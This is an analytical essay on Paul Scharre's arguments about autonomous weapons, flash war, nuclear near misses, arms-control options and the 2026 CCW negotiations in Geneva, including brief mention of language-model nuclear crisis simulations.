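If jamming has cut both radio links, people can't intervene, and the boats' behaviour depends on their instructions for lost communications. Scharre distinguished three kinds in 2016. A "fail-safe" boat could not use lethal force against a new threat, so it wouldn't shoot at the flare, but its owner might lose it in a real attack. A "fail-dangerous" boat may use limited force in self-defence, so two of them would fight until one sank or ran out of ammunition. A "fail-deadly" boat may also attack new targets that no person has approved, which could include a crewed ship nearby.

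Heather Roff, a researcher Scharre interviewed for the book, worried more about networked machines than isolated ones. If each boat can call on others, one that misreads a flare could set off a battle across the whole disputed area.

Even then, the governments would have to decide how to respond. So far, states have usually tolerated the loss of drones. Syria shot down an American drone in 2015, Turkey shot down a presumed Russian one a few months later, and neither incident led to a larger fight. Scharre notes that nobody disputed whose airspace it was in either case. In the East China Sea, where China and Japan claim the same islands, Japan said in 2013 that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, and China replied that it would treat this as an act of war. A brief exchange of fire between two boats is easy to imagine, but a war would also require linked weapons, deaths on a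 crewed ship, or a government that felt it could not back down.

### Petrov and the nuclear risk

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system signaled that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the satellites because he knew they were new. He also thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radar crews told him they saw nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the false alarm.

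Petrov used knowledge that the warning system did not have. A program that passed on every alarm would have reported an attack. But Petrov's job was to report, and other people would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. Some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that autumn and might have believed the warning. They might also have doubted it, as Petrov did, because the radars had detected no missiles. Scharre acknowledged in 2016 that one can only guess what would have happened.

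One good decision is also weak evidence that people are reliable. In October 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo after American ships dropped signalling charges. A more senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused his consent. The incident supports requiring several people to agree more than it supports relying on any one of them.

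Automating the launch decision would remove such people, and the Soviet Union partly automated it with a system called Perimeter. According to the accounts Scharre collected, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and the military command did not cancel the process, authority to launch passed to a duty officer in a bunker. This left the decision to a human but bypassed the country's leaders. The system had a sensible purpose, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to launch at the first warning. The danger was that its sensors might register an explosion that hadn't happened.

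Klare (2018), in a review also titled *Army of None*, raises another nuclear concern. States hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. If AI-equipped drones could track these submarines and launchers, a government might fear losing its missiles and fire first. Klare attributes this concern to Scharre as well. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre called a successful disarming strike "super unlikely", because the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at once. He still thought that a state that felt vulnerable might build more weapons or launch too early.

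### When automation buys time

Automation can also calm a crisis. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI could give leaders earlier and more reliable information about an apparent attack. He suggested a system whose only task would be to generate arguments that an alarm is false, for instance by checking whether someone has loaded a training tape. He would not trust AI to estimate the probability of an attack, because there is no data on surprise nuclear attacks to train or test it on.

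Autonomous weapons could also reduce the pressure to fire first. If a force depends on satellites to control its drones, an enemy gains a lot by destroying the satellites at the start. The enemy gains less if the drones can fight without them, but nobody can call back drones that are fighting without communications.

Leaders who distrust autonomous weapons may also be more careful around them, an idea Scharre calls the "mad robot" theory. It works only if leaders overestimate the danger, and he found little reason to expect them to judge it well. Horowitz considered a related scenario in which the 1962 blockade of Cuba used robot ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line. The threat would have put the burden of avoiding war on Moscow, but Kennedy could not have proved how the ships were programmed.

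Scharre's general rule is that automation increases stability when it supports human judgment and reduces it when it replaces that judgment. The rule is useful but covers only one side's decisions. For example, the US Army wants to cut the time between spotting a target and giving artillery its location from hours to minutes. Even if a person still approves every shot, the enemy has less time to think.

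### The "battlefield singularity"

In the same interview, Scharre described a larger change that some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for humans to control. This would be a lasting condition of warfare, whereas a flash war, as the book presents it, is an event in which particular machines interact badly and a crisis escalates out of control. Armies would reach the singularity by choosing to automate, because automation worked, and commanders would direct the fighting from the sidelines like coaches. Scharre anticipated part of this in the book when he warned that leaders could lose control even if every machine functioned properly.

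Scharre expects that in a flash war, an exchange of missiles would last perhaps ten hours and a ground invasion days or weeks, because aircraft and troops still have to travel. Even so, machines would be making too many decisions at once for people to follow.

He thought this was 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to change how they fight, but expected it much sooner in cyberspace. For the next five to ten years he predicted only isolated uses of autonomous weapons. If the reports from Ukraine are right, the first such use had already happened when he spoke, and Russia was launching such drones in waves seven months later. The early part of his timetable therefore looks too slow, though cheap drones that each pick one target are still far from a war run by machines.

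### What experiments can test

Flash war remains hypothetical. Scharre has no documented case and argues from markets, near misses and accidents. At the Carnegie Council he described two contests between machines, but neither tested whether a crisis would escalate. In trials at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, meant to develop tactics, swarms of ten small drones fought each other. In a DARPA competition meant to find and fix software flaws, computers attacked one another's software and repaired their own.

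Recent experiments put language models in the role of national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The paper reports that the models reasoned in sophisticated ways, which is relevant to whether an AI adviser could have weighed the evidence as Petrov did. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also examines how leading models handle escalation, nuclear proliferation and arms control.

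In the 21 games, Gemini played 10 of its 14 under a deadline and Claude only 6 of 14, so a difference between them could come from the time limit. A flash war also depends on one side acting before the other has had a chance to respond, which cannot happen in these games because they proceed in turns. A closer test would put two separately built automated forces into a staged crisis, with neither team knowing the other's software, and measure how far the fighting spread before the human supervisors stopped it.

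## Which limits on autonomous weapons are possible, and what governments have done

Accidents and runaway crises are practical reasons to limit autonomous weapons. Scharre also gives a moral reason, which he introduces with a story from Afghanistan in 2004.

Scharre was with a small Army sniper team near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six came up from a village with two goats. She walked a long loop around the soldiers and kept glancing at them. They heard chirping, which they took for whistling but later realised was a radio. She was reporting the soldiers' position to Taliban fighters, who soon arrived. When the soldiers later discussed what to do if this happened again, nobody suggested shooting the child.

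Scharre believes the law would have allowed the soldiers to kill the girl. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and scouting for the enemy counts, whatever the scout's age. He concludes that a robot that followed the laws of war perfectly would have killed her, and that this would have been wrong. His reading of the law is open to dispute. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued guidance, which not every army accepts, that troops may use no more force than they need. Engineers could also program a robot not to fire at children. But they would have to think of that case, and every similar one, before sending the robot out, whereas the soldiers needed no instruction.

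Soldiers are not always so restrained. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent civilian. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist Scharre interviewed, argues that machines could do better because they feel neither fear nor anger. A robot at a checkpoint can wait to find out whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family in a hurry, since an explosion may destroy only the robot. Scharre takes this argument seriously, because if such weapons did spare civilians, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths. But part of the benefit doesn't require autonomy. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is not in danger either, and software can warn a person that a target looks like a hospital.

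The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions, but they don't require a human to pull the trigger. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners object that nobody may be criminally responsible if an autonomous weapon kills civilians through an unforeseen fault, since neither the commander nor the programmer intended it. Accidents with ordinary weapons can also leave nobody criminally responsible. Scharre worries more about conscience, because killing may increase if nobody feels responsible for it.

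### What arms-control history suggests

Scharre reviews attempts to restrict weapons, from medieval popes' bans on the crossbow to modern treaties. He finds that a ban is more likely to last if the weapon seems horrific, its military value is modest, few states have to cooperate, and the line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is clear.

The ban on blinding lasers is a success. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The idea of deliberate blinding repelled people, and these lasers gave armies little that rifles didn't. The rule was also easy to state, and it still let armies use lasers to guide bombs or temporarily dazzle drivers at checkpoints.

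A 1936 protocol on submarine warfare was clear and legally binding, but it failed because it made submarines nearly useless. It required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking the ship. To obey, a submarine had to surface and give up its concealment, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to save. Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States all accepted the rule, and all broke it in the Second World War. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

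Scharre and Megan Lamberth, a CNAS colleague, developed these lessons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They distinguished states' desire for a limit from its feasibility, which the book had combined. States' desire for a limit depends on how a weapon's military value compares with the horror it inspires, while feasibility depends on factors such as the limit's clarity, the number of states involved and their ability to check on one another. Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI was infeasible but narrower limits were possible.

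Limits on autonomous weapons are especially hard to verify because autonomy depends on software. An update could allow a drone that now waits for a person's approval to choose its own targets, without changing how it looks. Scharre and Lamberth suggested intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, rules about behaviour that outsiders can observe, and controls on computing hardware. States rarely let rivals read their weapons' code, so rules about physical features and observable behaviour seem the most realistic.

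### Four options

The most ambitious proposal Scharre considers near the end of the book is a ban on fully autonomous weapons. States could keep weapons that a person directs and, depending on the wording, supervised defences such as Aegis. Inspectors would have to examine software and somehow make sure nobody changed it afterwards. The main objection is that the ban would reward cheating. A state that suspected its rival of keeping such weapons in reserve would have a strong reason to do the same. Scharre told the Harvard International Review, in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, that he didn't consider a ban "a practical reality", at least not one that included the major military powers.

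A narrower ban would cover only autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against radars, tanks and ships. Scharre thinks this ban has a better chance because militaries would give up less, and the moral case for it is also stronger, since a soldier can get away from a tank that a machine is targeting but has no similar escape from a machine that targets people. The ICRC has urged a ban of this kind since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and restrictions on the rest.

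Inspectors could look for small warheads and sensors suited to finding people, but a drone that hunts trucks may carry the same equipment. Wreckage may be more informative, as Ukrainian experts found with Russia's Molniya drones. That evidence comes only after an attack, and the accused state can deny it. The main objection to the narrower ban is that the war in Ukraine has given armies a reason to want such weapons.

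Scharre's "rules of the road" would restrict what autonomous weapons do near a rival's forces and leave states free to build them. They are modeled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised, among other things, that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns at each other. For uncrewed patrol boats in disputed waters, a rule might require them to hold fire until something has hit them. A boat that mistook a flare for gunfire would then not start a fight. Each navy can watch whether the other's boats comply, although nobody can see what the software would do in a situation that hasn't yet arisen. The rules are meant to prevent a war, and their weakness is that states would probably stop following them once one began.

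Horowitz and Scharre expanded this option in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report on confidence-building measures, steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to predict. They proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, visible markings for autonomous vehicles, and areas those vehicles would stay out of. In the Harvard interview, Scharre also wanted states to be more open about how they review new weapons for legality. As an even easier start, he suggested that Chinese and Russian officials say publicly that humans will always control the launch of nuclear weapons, as American officers had. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were probably able to agree because neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

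The last option is a general principle that humans must exercise judgment over the use of force. It would forbid attacks in which human involvement falls below some minimum, whatever the technology. Scharre likes that it starts from the human role, because a treaty that describes machines may soon be out of date. Outsiders could check compliance only indirectly, through an army's training, procedures and records. The principle is also vague, and unless states agree on the minimum, each can interpret it to permit what it already does. The Pentagon's directive already contains such a principle, and it would still allow Horowitz's missile that nobody can overrule.

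Campaigners reply that voluntary measures don't remove the danger, because the states most likely to misuse the weapons can refuse to join or abandon the measures later. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology. This is a fair criticism of rules of the road, which do not protect civilians from drones in an ongoing war.

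A binding treaty does not guarantee restraint either, as the submarine rule showed. A better precedent for the campaigners is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which most of the world joined without the United States, Russia or China. Mines became disreputable, and many states destroyed their stocks. But since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they want mines for defence against Russia. Their withdrawal fits Scharre's view that a ban weakens when a weapon's military value rises.

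### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is more about national power than limits on weapons. He argues that countries will compete in AI through data, computing hardware, skilled people, and institutions that can use the other three. He told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon's share of the world's research spending had fallen from 36% in 1960 to 3%, so it now has to get AI from private companies. The history of arms control is little help here, because those companies can set their own conditions.

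In 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March. By October, Horowitz and Kahn were describing the dispute as a rupture.

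In March 2026, Scharre took neither side outright in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but denied that ethical rules were holding it back, and blamed slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change. He also argued that armed forces need rules for their own benefit, because they want weapons that work as intended, and recalled how distrust had sidelined the Patriot air defense system in 2003.

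His other example compares two cyberweapons. Stuxnet, aimed at Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries in 2010, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, and in 2017 it spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and did $10 billion of damage.

This argument should appeal to officers who aren't moved by the story of the goat-herding girl, but it supports fewer limits. It gives a commander good reason to reject an unreliable weapon, but no reason to reject a reliable one that kills people who should have been spared. It also leaves open who should write the rules. A company's terms of use can change with its management or its contracts, and they don't bind its competitors.

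### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they gave an expert group a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to United Nations records, but left open whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

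The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns on international law, reported the proposal in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a number equal to more than three-quarters of the existing treaty's membership.

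Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the talks had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, adds that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

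Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the treaty's supporters gave up key wording on the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, under the draft, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". That wording already left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, both expressions were gone. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts are to report in 2028.

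The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because the experts are now to work on an instrument rather than only on its elements. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Any member can still veto the result in 2028, and an instrument containing only recommendations would satisfy the mandate.

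Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but they behaved differently. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. The same summary lists China among the states willing to consider a new protocol. China's willingness may mean little, because in 2022 it proposed prohibiting only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to switch off, and few armies would want such weapons.

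Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for mines. They have broad support. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Such a treaty could be much stricter than anything Russia would sign, but it would not bind Russia. Scharre told the Harvard International Review that the most effective agreement is whichever one states actually follow, and he most wanted to know what the United States, Russia and China could accept. By that measure, a strict treaty without those three countries would achieve little at first. Its supporters would be relying on disapproval to eventually change what the major powers do.

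Voluntary rules have not attracted the major powers either. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a declaration of principles, and the United States and China were not among them. Scharre prefers modest, non-binding steps because he expects powerful states to accept them more readily than a ban, but the result in Spain counts against that expectation.

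### How much influence the book has had

Scharre influenced policy most clearly through the 2012 directive, which came out six years before the book. CNAS also presented its analysis to CCW diplomats in 2015. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, later cited his work in its overview of AI and national security. The citation shows that his arguments reached officials, but not that they changed a decision.

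Some later policies resemble Scharre's options, but there is no clear sign that they drew on them. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is close to one of his four options, but the organisation had been working on the law and ethics of these weapons for years. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Horowitz and Scharre had recommended voluntary measures of this general kind two years earlier. Horowitz was at the Pentagon by 2023, so their ideas may have influenced the declaration, though many other people were making similar proposals. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American diplomats use, comes from the directive.
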